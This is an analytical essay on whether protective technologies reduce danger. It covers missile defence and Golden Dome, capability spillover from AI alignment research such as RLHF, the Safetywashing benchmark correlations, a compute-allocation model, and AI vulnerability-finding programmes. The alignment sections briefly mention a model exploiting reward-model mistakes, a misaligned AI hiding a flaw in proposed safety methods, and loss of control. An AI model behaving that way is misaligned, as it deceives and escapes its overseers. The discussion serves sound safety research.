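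The number of warheads rose for roughly the first half of the treaty's life, fell steeply in the 1990s, and kept falling after the treaty ended in 2002. The simple theory predicts neither the early rise nor the fall after 2002. Other causes, above all the end of the Cold War, probably explain most of the decline. The theory better explains the kinds of weapon Russia built. Lamb and Grego note that in 2018 Putin announced new delivery systems that he said were a direct response to the American withdrawal. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but a country has little reason to pay for weapons that evade interceptors unless it expects to face interceptors.

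### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. He named it Golden Dome, and in May he said it would cost 175 billion dollars and take three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now estimates 185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a system that broadly meets Trump's order at about 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years. This figure is not directly comparable with Guetlein's, because the budget office priced its own illustrative design. It did so because the Pentagon had published few details and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), had refused its requests for briefings.

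The illustrative design could fail Nitze's test by a wide margin. It includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit (The War Zone, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*), yet the space news site Payload says the estimate assumes an attack of only ten intercontinental missiles launched at once. So many interceptors are needed because satellites circle the Earth, and only a few are within reach of a launch site at any moment. The space layer accounts for about 70 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion acquisition cost, or about $70 billion for each of the ten missiles. This is a crude comparison, since the same satellites would cover launches from anywhere in the world, but no missile costs nearly that much. Without the space layer the total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), though the system would no longer do what Trump ordered.

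Guetlein seems to accept much of this. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that he said firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work over the long term. He has told Congress that he won't put the space interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

Russia and China have not always responded to Golden Dome in the same way. In their joint statement of 8 May 2025 they called it "deeply destabilizing". Less than two weeks later a Chinese spokeswoman said that it had "clear offensive implications", while the Kremlin called it a "sovereign matter" for the United States, according to TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation*. By January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was calling it "highly provocative". New START expired in February without a successor, and in May the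 two governments again condemned Golden Dome together, as Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* reports. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, but they set no timetable for talks on reducing nuclear risks.

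These are mostly words, and governments have reasons to protest a rival's weapons whether or not they plan to respond. Lamb and Grego note that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles now that New START no longer limits them, and that China is reportedly expanding its arsenal. But China's expansion began well before Golden Dome, and American critics of New START cited that expansion as a reason to let the treaty lapse. The public evidence doesn't show whether either country is responding to the other or both are doing what they had already planned.

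Congress may also decide the matter. In November 2026 Senate appropriators cut the administration's request for the coming year from 17.5 billion dollars to 9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. The savings may be sensible, but a half-funded programme that keeps its original aims could resemble the worst case in the game, in which one side never gets its shield but the other responds to it anyway.

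### The case for building one anyway

Supporters of missile defence can point to threats that deterrence doesn't cover. A threat of retaliation can't prevent an accidental launch, and it may not stop a leader who expects to die anyway. Five missiles launched by mistake would be a catastrophe without a shield, and the shield in the worked example would stop them all. Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, concentrates on attacks by "rogue" states with small arsenals and on decapitation, a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders before they can order a response. A shield of that size wouldn't save the United States from a full Russian attack, so Russia should have little to fear from it.

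This argument is strong where the arsenals differ greatly in size, but weaker for China. In the early 2000s China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, so a shield built to stop a North Korean attack could have looked to China much like one built to stop Chinese retaliation. China now has many more missiles, which may be partly a result of such fears, and this makes the same shield less threatening.

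Supporters also doubt that opponents respond as the theory predicts, and the record after 2002 gives them some reason to. Some see a shield as useful in negotiation. Cameron Chell, the head of the drone company Draganfly, calls Golden Dome "an incredible bargaining chip" in Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump’s Golden Dome as 'provocative'*. But a shield is most useful in negotiation to a government that is willing to give it up, and giving it up would leave the country without the protection.

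Mutual deterrence requires each government to threaten to kill millions of people who have no say in its opponent's decisions. If the threat fails, carrying it out protects nobody. This moral objection doesn't depend on predicting anyone's response. Reagan asked in 1983 whether it wouldn't be better to save lives than to avenge them. The American strategist Donald Brennan, who popularised the acronym MAD (mutual assured destruction) to disparage the idea, had argued much the same before the ABM Treaty.

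This objection is hard to dismiss, but a partial shield doesn't answer it. If country A can stop 20 of B's 100 missiles, it still has to rely on retaliation to deter B from launching the other 80. The objection supports a shield most clearly when both sides also get rid of their missiles, since the shield would then protect them against a cheat who had hidden a few. Disarming is dangerous, though, because if both sides cut their arsenals to 20 while only A has a shield, A can stop all of B's missiles and B has no deterrent left. The two sides would have to agree on the order of the steps, and each would need a shield before they gave up their last missiles.

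### What a planner has to know about the other side

With solar panels and the new encryption, a planner could judge the direction of the effect before estimating its size. That isn't possible with a missile shield, because the direction depends on quantities such as how many of B's missiles would survive a first strike and how much it would cost B to add more. It also depends on whether B's cheapest response is harmless to A, as submarines may be, or makes accidental war more likely, and on B's judgement of A's intentions, which A can influence but can't settle by declaration.

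A planner in country A also has to predict what her own government will do. *beyond defensive technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a country with better bunkers may be more willing to start wars. Even if today's leaders would never rely on the shield to start a war, their successors will inherit it, and country B has to plan for them too.

To call a technology defensive, a planner therefore has to forecast how other people will behave, which is often harder than forecasting the technology. The same is true wherever an opponent can adapt, as attackers in computer security do. But the planner can sometimes choose a form of protection that depends less on the forecast. If A places its interceptors around its missile silos instead of its cities, more of its missiles survive a first strike by B, but B can still retaliate against A's cities. Neither side then gains a better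 chance of attacking safely, whatever each believes about the other, as long as A can't easily expand the system to cover the whole country.

Golden Dome's focus on preventing decapitation has a similar advantage in principle, because protecting leaders from a surprise attack helps preserve the ability to retaliate. But the same interceptors might also shield those leaders after they had ordered a first strike, and Trump's original order calls for a system that would protect the rest of the population too.

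## AI safety research that also makes AI more capable

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, can increase a danger because it may also help companies build more powerful AI. This can happen without any opponent, whereas a missile shield can increase a danger because an opponent responds to it.

The DTD case for alignment research is that methods for making AI do what people intend should arrive before AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if they arrive in the other order. He doubts that restrictions could replace these methods, because people want AI so much and restrictions would remove much of its value. A factory can keep its robots away from workers, but a self-driving car has to share the road, and a system meant to answer any question can't be isolated either. He thinks it is more feasible to shape what a capable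 system tries to do than to confine one that is trying to do something else.

Alignment research is a safety technology because it changes AI itself. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes the system more useful, which attracts customers and investment. Capability spillover is the extent to which protective work like this also makes the danger arrive sooner.

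### How human feedback trains a model

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge, but it may still answer a question with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the web. RLHF usually turns the model into an assistant in three steps.

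1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The first model answers new requests, and a learning algorithm adjusts it towards answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started, since it could otherwise learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

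The usual reward model turns two scores into a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point higher, and to 95 per cent if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the human rankings as closely as possible. People can therefore teach the model things that they recognise but couldn't write down as rules. But the method rewards answers that look good to the person ranking them, whether or not they are good.

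In 2022 OpenAI published results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in this way. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models also made up facts less often. This was progress on alignment, because the models did more of what people asked. It was also commercially valuable, because people preferred the answers of a model less than a hundredth of the size. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, that November, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

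### Did RLHF mainly reduce risk or mainly make products possible?

Paul Christiano led the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defends his work on it between 2017 and 2020. He argues that researchers need to solve basic problems before they can make progress on harder ones, and that they learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. One of them, debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and it also requires training a model on expensive human judgements.

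He thinks the spillover was small because few people work on safety compared with capability, they aren't trying to speed up AI, and each extra researcher adds less to a field that already has many. He also thinks other companies would have adopted RLHF or something similar once it mattered commercially. He expects that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seems. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested heavily once they noticed what it could do, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later.

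One of the critics in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that training the model only to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

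The evidence on this last point was poor. OpenAI had offered two related models, one tuned by imitating highly rated answers and the other with full RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But the two may have differed in other ways. Another commenter objected that average scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves when users try to provoke it, and that this behavior matters a great deal to a large company. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that the first critic called it economically unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly.

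Another objection was that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it later, and that the size of a harmful side effect has to be compared with the size of the benefit. This seems right, and it means that settling the dispute requires estimating how large the effects were, as well as whether they were good or bad.

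### The spillover condition

Suppose a piece of research brings protection forward by d months, and spillover brings the danger forward by k × d months. The exposure gap then changes as follows:

reduction in the gap = d − k × d = (1 − k) × d

The work narrows the gap only when k is below 1. If d is 12 months and k is 1/3, the danger comes four months sooner and the gap shrinks by eight months. If k is 1.25, the danger comes 15 months sooner and the gap grows by three months. The formula assumes that protection would otherwise have arrived after the danger. If protection was going to arrive two months before the danger, research with d = 12 and k = 1.25 would create a one-month gap.

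Spillover also affects every other kind of protection. New laws, better computer security and defences against engineered diseases mostly follow their own timetables, and they lose calendar time whether k is 1/3 or 1.25. Suppose alignment failures would cause harm of u a month until alignment methods are ready, and misuse would cause harm of v a month until the law catches up. The research reduces the first gap by (1 − k) × d and lengthens the second by k × d, so it reduces total harm only if

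k < u / (u + v)

If the two harms are equally bad, k has to be below 1/2. A planner who cares about more than one danger therefore needs a lower spillover than the simple condition requires.

Christiano wildly guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks. A critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new investment was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. By his figures, RLHF brought the danger forward by 4 to 16 weeks, so it narrowed the gap between the danger and protection against it only if it brought protection forward by more than that. By Christiano's estimate of his own contribution, bringing protection forward by about a week would be enough.

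A few months is not implausible for a method on which so much later alignment work relies. But d is hard to estimate, even for an expert. Christiano expected more advanced methods such as debate to start working with fairly small language models, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger than he expected. He regards this as the most compelling objection to the early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and lost little.

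The argument that RLHF was inevitable helps both sides less than it seems to. If others would have developed it a year later, that limits how far the early work brought forward both the danger (d) and the protection (k × d). The ratio between them, k, may stay the same.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A funder would like to know k before paying for the research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the related question of whether researchers' safety tests measure anything other than general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, which companies have an incentive to do for public relations and researchers to win grants.

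Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. Stronger models tend to do better on all of these, so a single number for each model captured about 71 per cent of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by that number and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They set up every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model.

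| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 29% |
| GCG | resists computer-generated prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −28% |
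| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. By that standard about half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

The results also bear on whether people can predict the direction of a technology's effect. Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against several kinds of safety research, and found that such arguments were poor guides to the correlations. Two tests of resistance to deliberately misleading input had correlations of 82 per cent and −28 per cent, though they can sound equally distinct from capability. Results also differed between two measures of calibration. A well-calibrated model is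 right 70 per cent of the time when it gives its confidence as 70 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 96 per cent with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20 per cent. The Brier score also depends on how often a model is right, so it improves when the model knows more.

These correlations show how much safety scores rise when capability rises. They don't estimate k, because spillover is how much capability rises when people do safety research. A method could raise TruthfulQA scores without making a model better at mathematics, and a method for resisting attacks could turn out to be a breakthrough in training. To measure k, researchers would have to apply a safety method to a model, measure how much more capable it became, and then estimate how much that changed the date of dangerous AI. The last step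 is a forecast, and for RLHF it depended more on investors than on test scores.

The correlations do provide some information about d. If a safety property improves automatically as models become more capable, research on it brings protection forward by less, because the protection would have come anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy and knowledge of weapons. This advice is sensible for DTD too, although a property that improves with capability may still arrive too late.

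The study also covered only 26 models, so a correlation of up to about 39 per cent in either direction could easily be chance, and the results for CrowS-Pairs and GCG are hard to distinguish from zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and many were small. The study leaves out areas without established tests, including methods for looking inside a model and for detecting hidden triggers. Ren and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that theoretical work on alignment has been counterproductive as a guide to research. They measured alignment by whether people like a model's answers, while alignment theorists worry about systems that please people until it is too late. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment tests don't capture such cases.

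### Dividing computing power before the results are known

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works out how much spillover would matter but doesn't measure it. He imagines a regulator who must decide how an AI company divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. At the start, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

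In Gan's main scenario, AI advances from automating programming to surpassing top experts in 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as assumptions. He also works through a case in which the risk starts at 25 per cent.

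Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to the stock halves the danger. Half of this learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example through studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns:

speed of learning = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(safety share / 5%)

Doubling safety's share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The regulator may not reduce the value customers would have received during the 18 months by more than 11.5 per cent, or delay any stage of AI by more than a year.

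If customers give up the computing power, safety's share can rise to 14.8 per cent and stay there. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Using more of that computing power early reduces the chance to 51 per cent with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer and the company's services are less valuable at that stage. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, using more of it early reduces the chance to 14 per cent.

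The regulator could also take computing power from capability research, which would both speed up protection and slow down the danger. At the 14.8 per cent rule, each unit taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers, because safety researchers gain time. But customers then wait longer for better AI. In most of Gan's comparisons, which source involves the smaller sacrifice depends on how much of the computing power customers could use once capability research ends. If capability research takes more than 64 per cent of the total, taking from it is the smaller sacrifice however much customers could use. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and safety work. Both kinds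 of DTD reduce the danger in this scenario, so knowing the direction of their effects doesn't help the regulator choose between them.

Gan then supposes that the regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing which of 13 safety technologies is the real one. One is the main scenario, nine each change one feature of it, and three combine several changes. A single change might be that safety research is only a quarter as productive, that its results lose half their value as AI advances, or that the danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator picks the shares by minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Gan checked 11,804 possible divisions.

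If customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees, the rule gives 50 per cent to capability, 14.5 per cent to safety and 35.5 per cent to customers. For the ten technologies without spillover, this is the best of the divisions he checked, or within a rounding error of the best. The regulator therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing how productive safety research is. This result strongly favours DTD, but it doesn't mean that the rule makes people safe. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe is still 97 per cent, and if the full danger continues after the 18 months, it is 99 per cent. Regret is low in these cases because no available choice does much better.

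Whether safety research spills over into capability matters far more to the regulator's choice than whether it is productive. In three of the technologies, a unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability directly. The fixed rule then falls short of the best choice by up to 5.9 percentage points. If the regulator could find out in advance whether there was spillover, the largest shortfall would fall to zero, while finding out whether safety research was unproductive would leave it unchanged.

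Most of this regret arises because the fixed rule doesn't take advantage of the spillover. In the simplest case with spillover, the rule leaves a 58.7 per cent chance of catastrophe, only 0.6 percentage points more than without spillover. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could have reduced the chance to 53.2 per cent. When safety research also improves capability, better AI reaches customers sooner, so they lose less and the regulator can spend more on safety within the same limit.

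This happens because k is very small in Gan's scenario. Under the fixed rule, safety researchers learn in about 13.3 months what would otherwise have taken them 18, so d is about 4.7 months. By Gan's formulas, the spillover brings the most advanced AI forward by about six days, which makes k about 0.04. Even if computing power spent on safety advanced capability as much as computing power spent on capability does, k would be only about 0.2. Gan's numbers illustrate Christiano's argument for small spillovers: capability research starts with ten times as much computing power as safety research, so a little more makes little difference to it.

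His critics worried that RLHF had turned existing models into a product and so attracted billions of dollars. Gan's calculation leaves out this effect. It assumes that the company's computing power grows at the same rate whatever the researchers discover, and that spillover depends on how much computing power they use, not on how good their ideas are. The calculation may be a fair guide to routine safety work, but we can learn little from it about the occasional method that changes the whole industry.

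A regulator would also find it hard to measure the spillover. Gan reports that Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool, and that it relied on best-effort labels to estimate that safety received about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of 2026. Someone would have had to decide whether to label a project like RLHF as safety, capability or both.

### When AI does the alignment research

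AI systems, rather than humans, may be able to develop much of the protection. Some of it would then have to come after capable AI. Christiano already expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, partly because a system that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors.

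Even if AI researchers speed up alignment work, dangerous AI can still arrive before protection is ready, which reverses the order that DTD recommends. Suppose alignment requires 96 months of work at the human pace. AI researchers arrive in month 36 and do the remaining 60 months of work five times as fast, so protection is ready in month 48. If dangerous AI is also due in month 48, the two arrive together. But a company can use the same AI researchers to improve capability. If they halve the 12 months that remained before dangerous AI, it arrives in month 42, six months before protection is ready.

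Bringing all of AI forward makes this worse. If the AI researchers and the dangerous AI both arrive ten months sooner, in months 26 and 32, protection is ready in month 40 and the gap grows from six months to eight. The increase is only two months because the AI researchers do most of the work either way. If only the AI researchers arrive ten months sooner and dangerous AI still arrives in month 42, protection is ready two months before it. So DTD still applies, but it now recommends an order for developing AI systems. Those that can do safety research should come well before those that are dangerous, and companies should use the systems that can do safety research more for safety than for capability.

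The second part is difficult, since a system that can do one kind of research can probably do the other. One of Christiano's commenters made this point about future AI systems that generate and check ideas, which would be just as useful to reckless people. Gan's main scenario pessimistically assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast over the 18 months but doesn't make safety research any more productive.

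If AI speeds up safety research, it may be better to wait before spending heavily on that research. Gan finds that safety's share should normally fall over time relative to what customers receive. It should rise only if the productivity of safety research grows more than 3.16-fold over the period, and even that might not be enough. He tests a threefold rise, which is too small. So a planner who expects help from AI still needs to know roughly how much to expect before she delays work that people could do now.

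An AI system doing alignment research could have bad aims and propose a method with a hidden flaw, and people might not understand the method well enough to find it. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. Ren and colleagues examined two tests commonly used to study it and found that scores on them had correlations of 78 and 89 per cent with capability. Rising scores therefore don't show that people could catch a capable system that was misleading them. Human researchers will have to develop at least some oversight methods before companies rely on AI systems to do research, perhaps with help from weaker systems whose work they can still check.

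## AI that finds software flaws: giving defenders a head start

An AI model that finds flaws in software helps developers repair them, but it would help attackers exploit them just as well, so nobody can develop the protective ability alone. However, a company that has built such a model can let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, and some results are now available.

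### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls the general policy defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He proposed it in the essay "My techno-optimism" (27 November 2023, according to the news site ChainCatcher) and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). He argues that people should keep speeding up technology but concentrate on technologies that help them defend themselves. His main worry is superintelligent AI, which he thinks could doom or permanently disempower humanity.

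Defensive acceleration adopts DTD's aim of speeding up protective technologies but largely leaves out delaying dangerous ones. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, so protection shouldn't depend on giving more power to a central authority. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch its own programme.

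Giving defenders a head start is attractive because it should be useful in many possible futures. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, secure software will limit what people can do with it. If it arrives in 2050 or never does, secure software will still have stopped a lot of ordinary crime.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from a very different forecast. They expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, with its effects unfolding over decades, though they describe this as the median outcome, not a certainty. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence,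 and think such measures would make things worse.

Kapoor has since developed the contrast between resilience, which consists of many small interventions, and a single extraordinary intervention. According to the blogger Downes's summary of the argument, extraordinary interventions tend to restrict people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. They also limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm and bypass the normal processes of government.

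A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the forecast but concedes that the policy may be correct, though for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unusual, a country can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

People who disagree this much about the future agree that society should strengthen its defences now. That agreement is encouraging by the standard of robust decision making, but it covers only the general direction. Someone who expects change over decades can let programmers repair software at their usual pace, while someone who expects it within months will want to pay for emergency repairs. They may also disagree about whether to withhold a powerful model from the public, because that restriction is based on anticipated harm.

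### Who got the models first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged that such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners, who soon numbered about 50, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Their task was to repair the world's most important software before attackers had a comparable model.

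In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins. The middle tier adds authorised attack tests and is open only to organisations. The highest tier is for the few organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids, which Anthropic and the US government vet together.

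OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the models carry out advanced requests, such as developing an attack that combines several flaws. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests, the Blue version completed 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95 per cent. Blue users therefore get more help with routine defence but hardly any more with the most dangerous work.

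Neither company has found an easy way to decide whom to admit. Max Justicz, the co-founder of a robotics start-up and a hobbyist in security, joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that within two hours the model had found him a severe flaw that could let attackers take over servers. An attacker might pass the same check, but some security professionals complain that stricter checks and weaker models hold them back while attackers use freely available models with the safeguards removed. The companies face the break-even calculation with every applicant, because a single attacker could do more harm than many defenders prevent.

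These arrangements put defence first, but they are hardly decentralised. Two companies, sometimes with the US government, decide who may use the best tools for defence. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers will need access, while OpenAI reports only thousands of Daybreak users. OpenAI still controls access to its tools, but it has promised to widen it with 1 billion dollars of subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, open-source programmers and others who might not be able to pay.

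### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Between April and July, Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found by the models. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the true total may be at least five times higher.

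Repairs have been much slower. Developers repair a flaw by releasing a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. By October the programme had produced just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws.

OpenAI designed its Patch the Planet initiative to narrow this gap in open-source software. It pays security experts to check the models' findings, remove duplicates and write patches, so that maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after a project, have less to do. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), the initiative had recorded 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October. Its experts had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466.

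The lowest figures come from Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in early November. Anthropic had published 7,349 of them and marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September.

| What was counted | Flaws or findings | Repairs | Repairs as a share |
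|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scan, October | about 135,000 | about 9,300 | 7% |
| Patch the Planet, October | 1,995 | 466 | 23% |
| Published findings in Anthropic's ledger, November | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |

The ledger probably makes repair look worse than it is. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger lists about 1,670 findings as duplicates, up from two in September, and VulnCheck suggests that other people found and fixed some of these flaws first. Some findings don't need a repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner. They decided that 19 weren't security flaws and that six were minor,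 and hadn't yet judged the other nine.

Companies fix flaws in their own software much faster than outsiders can get them fixed in open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and that businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that users of its scanning tool marked over 70,000 findings as fixed in about three months. These users can change their own code whenever they like, but someone who finds a flaw in open-source software has to convince a maintainer to fix it. OpenAI cites research in which 94 per cent of widely used projects relied on fewer than ten developers for almost all their new code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

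In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average over completed repairs leaves out the slow ones.

The most important repair took ten weeks and was to PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the PHP Foundation had known about an underlying fault since 2024, but couldn't find a way to exploit or fix it. Researchers began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and had shown by 11 August that attackers could use the fault. The repair required major changes to the core of PHP, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how security companies prepared other protections in the meantime. The repair came out on 21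 October, a day early because information had leaked. Websites on PHP 8.1 or older won't get an official repair.

Patches can also break things. The security company Trail of Bits, which runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, examined more than 130 accepted changes and found that they had introduced 21 faults. None of the faults weakened security, and most affected some other function of the program. The company was reviewing its own work, but the result still shows why maintainers don't accept every patch immediately.

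### How long the head start lasts

Attackers don't need access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models if they can download one that is just as good. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The time open-weight models take to catch up with those companies' models is therefore a rough measure of how long the defenders' head start lasts.

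The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two leading open-weight models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks that a model had to break into without help. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the better model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months.

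Suppose defenders repair a constant share r of the remaining flaws each month. Then

share repaired after m months = 1 − (1 − r)^m

If r is 15 per cent, they repair 48 per cent of the flaws in four months and 68 per cent in seven. The 15 per cent is invented, but the Patch the Planet numbers allow a rough estimate. Maintainers accepted patches for 23 per cent of the findings in about four months. That is 6 per cent a month if researchers found all the flaws at the start, or 13 per cent if the findings arrived at a steady pace, because most would then have been less than four months old. Anthropic's ledger implies a far lower rate, because it recorded only 15 new repairs in eight weeks when about 2,300 published findings were outstanding.

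| Repaired each month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Anthropic's ledger) | 2% | 3% |
| 6% (Patch the Planet, all findings at the start) | 22% | 35% |
| 13% (Patch the Planet, steady arrival) | 43% | 62% |
| 15% (invented) | 48% | 68% |

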